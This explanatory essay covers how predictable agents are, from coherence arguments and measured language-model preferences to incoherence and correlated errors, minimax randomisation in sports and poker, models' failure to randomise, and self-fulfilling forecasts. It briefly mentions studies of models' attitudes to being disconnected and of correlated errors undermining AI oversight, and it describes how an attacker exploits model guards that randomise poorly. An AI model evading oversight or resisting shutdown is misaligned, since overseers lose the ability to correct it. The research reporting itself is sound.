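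According to coherence arguments, an agent that doesn't choose as if maximising expected utility will sometimes end up worse off by its own standards. Avoiding guaranteed losses would give an AI a reason to follow expected utility theory. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky remarks that an AI would have no reason to follow the theory just because academics like it.

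The trader's scheme works only if Ben is short-sighted. If Ben knows that all three offers are coming, he can see that accepting the first swap would end up losing him a penny, and refuse it. A second gap is in the mathematics. The best-known theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if they obey certain axioms. It doesn't mention traders or losses. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that the theorems people usually cite don't show that an agent who breaks the axioms will lose anything. Showing that requires a separate argument, such as Gustafsson's.

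### Any behaviour maximises something

The argument also assumes that Ben cares only about fruit and money. He might instead care about the whole course of events, and his favourite course might be the one in which he swaps the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and then pays a penny to get an apple back. In that case he got what he wanted.

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, generalises this to every agent. Let $h$ be a complete history of what an agent saw and did, and define

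$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one the agent would take at that point} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent maximises Shah's function $u$ by doing whatever it does. The function fits Deep Blue no better than it fits a robot that only twitches. A forecaster who knows only that an agent maximises some utility function therefore cannot rule out any action. To write down $u$, the forecaster would already have to know everything the agent was going to do, so the function is useless for prediction, like Dennett's example of a lectern that wants to stay where it is.

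Few people dispute that any record of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, and AI Impacts accepts this in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* People disagree about whether anything pushes real systems away from strange utility functions. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the coherence arguments themselves do.

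Training is a more obvious source of pressure. If developers reward a program for its results, a program that trades in circles earns less reward, so this habit is unlikely to survive. A forecaster can then reasonably assume that the program cares about outcomes, and probably about the kind that earned rewards. But he infers this from how the developers trained the program, and couldn't have deduced it from the program's rationality.

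### Asking language models what they prefer

We can measure how consistent preferences are if we restrict them to a fixed list of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for 23 language models, using 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the two outcomes swapped and recorded how often the model chose each one.

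They then looked for circles like Ben's. Three outcomes give three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of answers, two of which are circles. A model answering at random would therefore go in a circle a quarter of the time. The measured rate of circles fell as models got more capable, to below 1% for the largest.

To test whether a utility function could describe the choices, the researchers gave each outcome $x$ a bell curve of utilities with mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

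$$\Phi(d/s), \quad \text{where } d = \mu_x - \mu_y \text{ and } s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

This is the formula for the chess player who misjudges two close moves, except that the size of the error can differ between options. The fitted curves predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. A forecaster who had seen enough of a model's earlier answers could therefore predict new ones, and could do so more accurately for more capable models.

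Measured preferences predict a model's answers less well outside the A-or-B format. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility just over 60% of the time. This share grew with scale, but the measured preferences would still have been wrong about just under 40% of the largest models' answers.

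Because the method averages over both orders of the options, a model that always answers "A" looks indifferent between every pair of outcomes, even though its next answer is easy to predict. The method measures strategies, and a model's strategy can be stable while its individual answers vary. The models also could not answer that they had no preference, so some of the apparent preferences may exist only because the models had to choose.

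One of the results is evidence against greater consistency. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between \$1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, and larger models fitted one better than smaller models did. On such a curve, a sum $x$ due in $t$ months is worth $x/(1+kt)$ now. If $k = 1$, an agent offered \$1,000 today or \$1,500 next month takes the \$1,000, because the later sum is worth only \$750 to it. If both dates are a year later, the two sums are worth $1000/13 \approx \$77$ and $1500/14 \approx \$107$, so it plans to wait for the larger one. If it uses the same curve when the year is up, it will change its mind.

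Mazeika and colleagues emphasise instead that a hyperbolic curve gives a lot of weight to the distant future. Both readings are fair, but a forecaster has to care about the reversal. The larger models' preferences between outcomes contained fewer circles, while their choices about money over time came closer to a pattern that economists use as a standard example of inconsistency. (The main analysis of these choices also left out models whose answers were too erratic to give a curve.)

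### The same mistake or a different one

All these tests needed only short answers, but many of the tasks people now give AI systems take hundreds of steps. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, proposed that more intelligent agents are less consistent, so that a single goal explains less of what they do. His evidence was a small survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, famous people, organisations and machine learning models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well one consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. In each category, those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for consistency.

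The six people disagreed widely about consistency, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. He also suggested that it could mislead, because crows might pursue their goals as consistently as sea anemones do but seem less consistent to us because we understand fewer of their actions. Chess experts similarly looked erratic under a model that didn't include the board.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, replaced the opinions with repeated measurements. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

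$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its average answer is right and all of its error comes from scatter.

One of their tasks was SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix a reported software fault and automatic tests check the result. Suppose there are ten tests. One agent passes the same five on every run, and another passes each of the ten on half of its runs. Both have an average error of 0.5. The first has a squared bias of 0.5 and no variance. The second has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so its incoherence is 0.5. After watching 30 runs, a forecaster would know exactly which tests the first agent will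 fail next time, but could predict the second agent's result on each test no better than chance.

The other tasks were two sets of multiple-choice questions (GPQA on graduate-level science and MMLU on general knowledge), questions about the model's attitudes to things like being disconnected, and a small artificial problem. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025.

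### Longer reasoning

On every kind of task, models were more incoherent where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly expected, because models think longer about hard questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared runs of the same model on the same question, splitting them into two groups at the median length. The longer runs were much more incoherent on both GPQA and SWE-bench, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

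This is the paper's most useful result for a forecaster. Since total error was similar in both groups, a larger share of variance means the answers were more scattered. We don't know whether the extra reasoning caused this, because a model may reason for longer when it is already confused. Telling models to think for longer, using the settings their developers provide, slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. That result fits the confusion explanation better than the idea that longer thinking scatters the answers.

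The scatter also shrinks if someone averages several attempts. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance between group averages fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. A forecaster can therefore predict the average of 32 attempts much better than any single attempt. But an agent can't average its attempts when the action is sending an email or deleting a file.

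### Larger models

The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, tested up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call that trend noisy. Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern on MMLU, while Llama 3 models didn't show the rise. Reasoning length predicted incoherence much better than size did.

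The share of error due to variance rose most clearly on the artificial problem. The researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks ended closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The variance here measures how much the end points differed between starting points. The networks always chose their most likely next step, so nothing about them was random, and someone with a copy of a network could have predicted every step.

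*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that most of the "Hot Mess" experiments show incoherence staying the same or falling as models get larger. It also argues that the definition of incoherence is misleading, because a model with a tiny bias and a small variance counts as extremely incoherent even though it almost never goes wrong, and a rock counts as perfectly coherent.

A multiple-choice question illustrates the problem. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If we measure error by squared distance, as Hägele and colleagues did in one version of their analysis, the squared bias is $2(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $2p(1-p)$, so the incoherence is $p$. The second column of the table gives the accuracy of a forecaster who knows the model's most common answer and always guesses it.

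| Model is right | Forecaster is right | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.02 | 0.99 |

Between the second row and the last, the model becomes far easier to predict, yet its incoherence nearly doubles. Incoherence describes only how the remaining error divides into bias and variance, so a forecaster can't conclude from its rise with size that larger models are less predictable. To judge that, the forecaster needs the variance itself. In this example, incoherence approaches 1 even though the model's wrong answer is always the same, because the forecaster can't tell which attempts will produce it.

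One of the researchers replied to the critic that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The current version of the paper uses the term "error-incoherence" but still concludes that advanced AI will probably fail on complex tasks in ways that look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is thin, because most of the tasks had a right answer that training had pushed the models towards. The researchers themselves warn that bias could dominate where developers had trained a model on a badly chosen objective.

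### Different models, same mistakes

A forecaster could also use one AI model to predict another. If skill made models alike, this should work best for the most capable ones. But two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so their agreement on right answers can't show whether they are alike in other ways.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions). Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong answers, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with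 13% for random choice.

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate. According to the researchers' statistical model for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that models' wrong answers were correlated strongly enough to sort the models into families.

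Shared training data can explain why two models pick the same wrong answer, since companies train their models on much of the same text. Choosing the best action can't directly explain it. Mazeika and colleagues suggest the same cause for a related finding, that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. Neither study varied the training data, so this explanation remains a guess.

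Some of the agreement could come from the questions themselves. Writers of multiple-choice tests include wrong answers that look right, and a model has to know something about the subject to fall for them. Answer keys also contain errors. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of the questions, and two models that answer those questions correctly are each marked wrong on 10% of the whole test. Then, of the questions on which both are marked wrong, both are actually right on at least three in ten. This share grows as the models improve, so some of the rise in agreement with accuracy could come from optimal choice, with both models picking the correct answer.

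A third dataset uses human ratings instead of an answer key. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and labelled 450 of the pairs by hand. The models' departures from the human ratings were strongly correlated, and again more so for more accurate models. Human ratings are a weaker standard than an answer key because they are a matter of judgement, so shared departures may reflect shared taste more than shared error.

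These correlations can greatly affect the people the models judge. The researchers simulated 20 firms filling the same job, with each firm interviewing the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms ranked at random, $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. An applicant rejected by one model can therefore predict the next firm's answer much better than if the firms ranked at random.

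Chess engines offer a rough comparison. Leela and Stockfish got their knowledge of chess from different sources and agreed on fewer than half of their moves. That percentage can't be compared directly with agreement on multiple-choice answers, because choosing a move is a different kind of choice. A cleaner test would train language models to equal skill on separate collections of text and count how often they still made the same mistakes.

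## Games in which the best strategy is to randomise

In some games, an opponent wins by correctly guessing a player's move, so a capable player has to be hard to predict, at least from one move to the next. This differs from answering a multiple-choice question, where a language model loses nothing if a forecaster guesses its answer.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, Ana and Ben each hide a penny under a hand, heads up or tails up, then uncover them together. Ana wins Ben's penny if the two match, and Ben wins hers if they differ. If heads were Ana's best choice, Ben could work that out and play tails, and then Ana should have played tails too. The same argument rules out tails and any rule that Ben can work out, such as alternating between the two. No pair of definite choices is a Nash equilibrium, because the loser would always have done better by playing the other side. Sherlock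 Holmes has the same problem when he must choose a railway station to escape Professor Moriarty.

Ana can solve this problem by tossing her penny. If she plays heads with probability $p$ and Ben knows $p$, he wins an average of $2p-1$ pennies per round by playing tails and $1-2p$ by playing heads. At $p = 0.6$, he can win an average of a fifth of a penny per round by always playing tails. A fair toss sets $p = 0.5$, so he wins nothing on average whatever he does.

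The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a similar safe strategy exists for both sides in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Let $A$ be the table of the first player's winnings, and let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' mixed strategies, written as lists of probabilities. The first player's average winnings are then $x^{T}Ay$, and the minimax theorem states that

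$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{T}Ay \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{T}Ay \;=\; v$$

On the left, the first player announces her probabilities and the second player replies as well as he can. On the right, he announces first. By the theorem, the order makes no difference to the result $v$, which is called the value of the game. In matching pennies it is zero. If the players had to announce their coins instead of their probabilities, whoever went first would lose a penny every time. So a player who has chosen the right odds loses nothing if her opponent predicts her strategy perfectly, but she does lose if he can predict her actions.

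### The odds of a penalty kick

A penalty reaches the goal too quickly for the goalkeeper to wait and see where it is going, so the kicker and the keeper choose a side at about the same time. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, used 1,417 penalties from professional matches to estimate how often kickers score for each pair of choices. A kicker's strong side is the one he finds more natural to shoot towards, which is his own left if he is right-footed.

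| | Keeper dives to the weak side | Keeper dives to the strong side |
|---|---|---|
| Shot to the weak side | 58.30% | 94.97% |
| Shot to the strong side | 92.91% | 69.92% |

The equilibrium follows from the indifference condition, which says that each player's odds must leave the *other* player indifferent between the actions he uses. If the kicker's odds made one dive better, the keeper would always dive that way, and the kicker should then shoot the other way. Let $p$ be the probability that the kicker shoots to his weak side. The keeper is indifferent when both dives concede equally often:

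$$58.30p + 92.91(1-p) = 94.97p + 69.92(1-p)$$

This gives $p = 0.385$. Let $q$ be the probability that the keeper dives to the weak side. The kicker is indifferent when both shots score equally often:

$$58.30q + 94.97(1-q) = 92.91q + 69.92(1-q)$$

This gives $q = 0.420$. With these probabilities the kicker scores 79.6% of the time, which is the value of the game. In Palacios-Huerta's data, kickers shot to the weak side 40.0% of the time and keepers dived there 42.3% of the time. Both figures are within two percentage points of the prediction. The table simplifies the game, since players sometimes shoot down the middle.

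### What the goalkeeper can predict

A keeper who knows the kicker's odds can guess "strong side" every time and be right on 61% of kicks, but this doesn't help him save more penalties. If he always dives to the strong side, the kicker scores $0.385 \times 94.97 + 0.615 \times 69.92 = 79.6\%$ of the time, and if he always dives to the weak side, the kicker still scores 79.6%. The best forecast of the kicker's side has an expected log loss of 0.667 per kick, barely less than the 0.693 for a fair coin, and studying the kicker's past kicks cannot reduce it further.

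If the keeper could predict each shot from the kicker's run-up, the kicker would score at most 69.9% of the time, by always shooting to his strong side. That is about ten percentage points less than he would score if his shots were unpredictable.

At these odds, the kicker's two shots are equally likely to score, just as a bridge and a tunnel can both take 25 minutes. Ana can choose between equally fast routes however she likes, because no one gains by guessing which one she takes, but a keeper does gain by guessing the kicker's shot. If the kicker shot to his strong side 70% of the time, a keeper who noticed could always dive there, and the scoring rate would fall to 77.4%. The loss is small because 70% is only slightly off the right odds, so players get only weak feedback to correct such errors.

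Some zero-sum games have more than one equilibrium, but a forecaster can predict their value without knowing which one the players will use. Suppose $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ are both equilibria, and write $u$ for the first player's average winnings. Then

$$u(x,y) \ge u(x',y) \ge u(x',y')$$

The first step holds because $x$ is a best response to $y$, and the second because $y'$ is the second player's best response to $x'$. Swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse inequality, so all these quantities are equal. It also follows that $x'$ and $y$ together form an equilibrium. Each player can therefore pick a strategy from any equilibrium without coordinating. This doesn't hold for Ana and Ben's drive home from the stadium, which isn't zero-sum. If Ana took the bridge as in one equilibrium and Ben took it as in the other, both would be late.

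### How closely people come to the equilibrium odds

In most sports, researchers can't compute the equilibrium odds. In tennis, for example, nobody can see which side the receiver expects the serve to come to, so there is no table like the one for penalties. Researchers instead test two consequences of equilibrium. Every action a player uses should succeed equally often, and each choice should be independent of earlier ones, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. Palacios-Huerta found that penalty takers and goalkeepers passed both tests.

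People did less well in an early laboratory test, which Barry O'Neill published in 1987. In his experiment, 25 pairs of people played a card game 105 times. Each player had an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and both showed a card at the same time. The first player won if both showed jokers or if they showed two different number cards. Otherwise the second player won. In equilibrium, each player shows the joker 40% of the time and each other card 20% of the time, and the first player wins 40% of the rounds. In the experiment, the first players won 41% of the rounds and showed the joker 36% of the time, while the second players showed it 43% of the time.

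The close match in wins is weaker evidence than it looks, because two players who ignored the rules and chose among the four cards with equal probability would also have come close, with the first player winning 44% of the time. James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed the data in 1990 and found that individual players departed from the equilibrium and that their choices depended on earlier rounds. An opponent who had kept track could have predicted some of their cards.

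In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders tested whether professional tennis players randomise their serves optimally, using ten matches between top men. They treated each server on each side of the court as playing a separate game, 40 in all, and compared how often he won the point after serving to the receiver's left and to his right. The win rates were as similar as equilibrium predicts. However, the servers switched between left and right more often than they would have at random. People tend to expect random sequences to alternate more than they do, and a receiver who knew this about a server could expect the next serve to go the other way slightly more often than not.

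A pattern like this isn't always a mistake. A server may hit a spot better when he has just hit it, or a receiver may return better from the side where he has just received. Either effect would make the best odds of serving to each side depend on the previous serve. In 2007, Hsu and colleagues studied a larger set of tennis matches and found that players' serves were independent of their previous ones.

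Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, studied more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 play choices in American football. They found that pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both avoided repeating their last choice. By their rough estimate, correcting these errors could win a football team more than half a game a year and a baseball team up to two, or about 1% of its 162 games. A sample of a few hundred pitches would have been too small to detect these errors. The conclusion also depends on how well the researchers measured the value of a pitch. A fastball that gets hit may still have been the right choice if it made the next pitch harder to hit.

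Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, analysed nearly half a million tennis serves from over 3,000 matches. They showed that the statistical tests in earlier studies aren't valid for samples this large, and developed one that is. Men's win rates were very close to the equilibrium prediction, and women's somewhat less so. In both groups, higher-ranked players came closer to equilibrium.

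A forecaster who assumes equilibrium will predict a top player's strategy and win rates more accurately than a lower-ranked player's. But the forecaster will find it harder to predict where the top player's next serve will go, because equilibrium also requires serves to follow no usable pattern.

It is less clear whether this skill transfers to other games. In *Experientia Docet* (2008), Palacios-Huerta and Volij had professional footballers and college students play an abstract version of the penalty game in a laboratory. The professionals came very close to equilibrium and the students did not. The same difference appeared in O'Neill's card game, which was new to both groups. But when Wooders reanalysed the data in 2010, he found that professionals who overused a card in the first half of the experiment tended to underuse it in the second, perhaps to balance their totals. Independent random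 choices wouldn't produce that pattern, and the students' choices were closer to random in this respect.

### Poker programs

Poker shows how randomising works in a game with hidden information. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot, Ana bets another 100, and Ben has a hand that beats only a bluff. Calling costs him 100 if Ana has a strong hand and wins him 200 if she is bluffing. He is indifferent between calling and folding when the probability $b$ of a bluff satisfies $200b = 100(1-b)$, so one in three of Ana's bets should be a bluff. If she never bluffed, Ben would fold every time and her strong hands would earn less. If she bluffed half the time, he would always call. Ben can know that a third of these bets are bluffs without knowing whether this one is. Ana doesn't need a coin to randomise, since she can let her hidden cards decide when she bluffs, which looks random to Ben.

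Researchers compute such strategies by having a program play against itself and shift probability towards the actions that would have earned more. According to *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* (2026), one algorithm of this type, CFR+, is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta used it to solve two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Their strategy was so close to equilibrium that a person playing against it for a lifetime couldn't have been confident of beating it. They also found that the game favours the dealer by about 0.09 of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the stakes). In 2017 the program Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of the two-player game without a limit on bets.

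The professionals could learn a great deal about how Libratus played, but they couldn't profit from it. Against weak players, though, an equilibrium strategy isn't the most profitable one. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors, a player who chooses all three with equal probability breaks even on average, while one who always plays paper wins more often than they lose. The second player is also easy to predict, and would lose to an opponent who noticed.

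For this reason, winnings alone don't show how well a player randomises. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten language models played 900,000 hands of two-player poker against one another. The most successful, GPT-5.2, won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands. But the researchers showed both players' cards after every hand so that models could learn each other's habits, and no equilibrium program took part. GPT-5.2's profit shows that it was good at beating the nine other models, but not how much a strong opponent could win from it.

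### Language models asked to toss a coin

Language models can fail to randomise when asked to, even though they write by drawing each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the stated probability of "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly 100% of the time. All eight models tested switched abruptly from one answer to the other near 50%. In a version of matching pennies, models worked out the right odds in their reasoning and then failed to follow them.

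Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, drawing 1,000 samples from each. When they asked for one sample at a time, ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. The failures follow patterns that a forecaster can use. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of cases, and its coin tosses came up heads 85% of the time. The bias isn't universal. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models' coin tosses were nearly fair in one language and very unfair in another, and that most of the models tested chose four-digit PINs almost uniformly.

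Such habits matter when someone tries to exploit them. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the odds should attack the server the guard inspects least. Against a perfectly random guard, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time. Against three Gemini models, the attacker would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, because each model almost never inspected one of the servers.

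In *Do Language Models Mix*, Foster (2026) separated choosing the right odds from carrying them out. He used a variant of matching pennies in which Ana wants to match and Ben wants to differ. Ben earns $2u$ for a mismatch and $u$ for a match. Ana earns $u$ for a mismatch, $2u$ for a match on the second option and $ku$ for a match on the first, where $k$ is 2, 4 or 8. Raising $k$ makes the first option look more attractive to Ana, yet in equilibrium she still chooses it half the time, because her odds have to keep Ben indifferent between the options and his prizes haven't changed. Ben adjusts instead, choosing the first option with probability $1/k$.

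People find this hard. In an earlier experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of the people in Ana's role chose the first option at $k=8$. When Foster let his six models reason first, each chose it in 95 to 99.7% of replies. If Ben knows that Ana chooses the first option 96% of the time, he can always pick the second and earn $1.96u$ on average, compared with $1.5u$ in equilibrium.

At $k=2$ the models almost always chose whichever option the prompt listed first. Foster had listed each option first in half of the prompts, so the models chose each about half the time overall and seemed to mix perfectly. Someone who saw the prompt could have predicted nearly every answer.

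Reasoning made the models more predictable. Foster read a sample of their replies and found that some models computed the equilibrium odds, then gave reasons for picking a single option. In Ben's role, they sometimes picked the second option because it had the higher probability in equilibrium. In a second task, he gave the models the odds to use. Without reasoning, the choices of Qwen3.8, an open-weights model, missed those odds by 9.1 percentage points on average. With reasoning, they missed by 18.4 points because the model always chose the more likely option.

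Showing the models their earlier choices brought the totals closer to the stated odds but introduced a new pattern. When told to choose each of two options half the time, Gemma 4 chose each exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. A fair coin would do this in about 12 of them. Most models also switched too often, as the tennis players did. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) found that in repeated rock-paper-scissors, the result of one round influenced the next choice in 63 of 126 runs by models and for 36 of 90 people.

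Models randomise much better when they can ask a separate program for a random number. With that tool, the average error in Foster's second task fell to between 0.9 and 3 percentage points for all six models, about what perfect randomising would produce in samples of that size. But in the game, several models often didn't use it. Gemma 4 asked for a random number in only 7% of its decisions when $k$ was 4 or 8. An informed opponent could still earn 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the models. Against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, any gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

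Whether stronger models randomise better therefore depends on whether they are given a random number to work from. Gu and colleagues found that larger and newer models still failed when they had to produce the randomness themselves. When given a random number, Qwen3 models needed at least 4 billion parameters to turn it into a uniformly random digit, and at least 8 billion to convert it to a bell curve. Some of the bias seems to come from the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Asked for a random digit, one Qwen3 model gave a single digit a probability of 66%, while the version from before those stages gave no digit more than 14%. Yang and Zhang suggest that rewarding models for correctly answering questions with one right answer teaches them to avoid variety, but neither study varied the training to test this.

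The opponent must also be unable to predict the random numbers. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code to draw a number, the code returned the same number on every run, probably because the system that ran it started from a fixed seed each time. Instructing the models to take the seed from the clock helped, though the weaker ones didn't always do so. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if a model invents its own seed, an adversary who knows the prompt may be able to predict it. An opponent who predicted the seed could work out the model's next move exactly, even if the model randomised with exactly the right probabilities.

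## Predictions that the predicted agent knows about

An opponent who has predicted a player's next move should keep the prediction secret, because a player who learned of it could do something else. Many forecasters, however, have to make their predictions public. A radio station announces which road will be busy so that drivers can avoid it, and if enough of them do, the announcement turns out wrong. A self-consistent forecast stays true after the agents it concerns learn of it and react. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1920s about when such a forecast exists.

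### Holmes and Moriarty

The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the problem with a story by Arthur Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes leaves London on a train to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent. As the train pulls out, he sees Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, on the platform. Holmes expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and catch him at Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury, the only stop on the way, and watches Moriarty's train go past.

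Sakai (2021), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games*, quotes a question Morgenstern asked about this story in a 1928 book on economic forecasting and again in a 1935 article: what if Moriarty had been cleverer? He would have foreseen that Holmes would get off at Canterbury, and stopped there. A cleverer Holmes would have foreseen that and stayed on to Dover, and so on without end. Each further step of reasoning reverses the answer, so more intelligence doesn't bring either man closer to a decision.

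Economists had described an equilibrium over time in which everyone's plans fit together. As *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) explains, this seemed to require each person to foresee the future prices on which their choices depend. But those prices depend on what other people do, which depends on what they foresee. Morgenstern concluded that this assumption of perfect foresight is self-contradictory.

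Von Neumann's minimax theorem had appeared in the same year as Morgenstern's book. According to Sakai, Morgenstern learned of the theorem only when a mathematician pointed it out to him after the 1935 article. The two men later met at Princeton, and their 1944 book gave an answer. They scored each outcome by its value to Moriarty and assumed that Holmes wanted the score as low as possible. *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* (Carter, 1988) reproduces these scores.

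| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty scores 100 if he catches Holmes. He scores −50 if Holmes reaches the Continent and 0 if Holmes gets away but is still in England. Let $p$ be the probability that Holmes goes to Dover. Moriarty gets the same average score at either station when

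$$100p = -50p + 100(1-p)$$

so $p = 0.4$, and Holmes should get off at Canterbury with probability 0.6. Let $q$ be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover. Holmes does equally well either way when

$$100q - 50(1-q) = 100(1-q)$$

so $q = 0.6$. The average score is 40. The men end up at the same station 48% of the time, Holmes escapes from Canterbury 36% of the time, and he reaches the Continent 16% of the time.

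These odds stop the endless reasoning because Holmes, like a penalty taker who shoots with the right odds, loses nothing if his opponent knows them. Moriarty therefore gains nothing by thinking further, but his best guess about what Holmes will actually do is still wrong four times in ten.

The odds depend on the scores, which the two authors simply chose. If Moriarty minded both kinds of escape equally, each man should toss a fair coin, and Holmes would die half the time. The method also assumes that the two sides want exactly opposite things, which is rarely true of buyers and sellers.

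Even the inventors of the theory confused the odds with the result. In a footnote, they wrote that Holmes was "as good as 48% dead" when his train left London. Carter objects that 48% is the chance, before the journey, that Holmes will die, and that afterwards he is either dead or alive. They also called Doyle's ending somewhat misleading, because Holmes wins completely although the odds favour Moriarty. But Doyle had given each man his more probable choice, and that combination had a 36% chance of occurring, so the ending is hardly surprising.

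### Finding a figure that comes true

According to Perdomo (2025), *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Morgenstern also thought accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false.

Suppose a radio station announces each morning what share of drivers will take the bridge. If it announces $p$, the share who take it is

$$f(p) = 0.8 - 0.4p$$

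If the station announces that nobody will use the bridge, 80% of drivers use it. If it announces that everybody will, 40% do. Suppose 80% of drivers took the bridge before the forecasts began. If the station forecasts 80%, only 48% take the bridge. The forecast would have been correct if the station had not announced it.

The station needs a figure that comes true when announced, so that $p = f(p)$:

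$$p = 0.8 - 0.4p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{0.8}{1.4} \approx 0.571$$

If the announced forecast is 57.1%, then 57.1% of drivers take the bridge. Some drivers change their plans because of the forecast, but the figure already accounts for those changes.

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that, under general conditions, at least one forecast will be correct even after it is announced. The economist Herbert Simon proved a similar result in the same year. Let $f(p)$ be the outcome when the forecast $p$ is announced, where both are shares between 0 and 1. If $f$ is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump, then at least one $p$ satisfies $p = f(p)$. Since $f(p)$ is never below 0 or above 1, the gap $f(p) - p$ can't be negative at $p=0$ or positive at $p=1$. The gap is also continuous, so it must be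 zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1. For forecasts made up of several figures, such as a list of prices, the proofs use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

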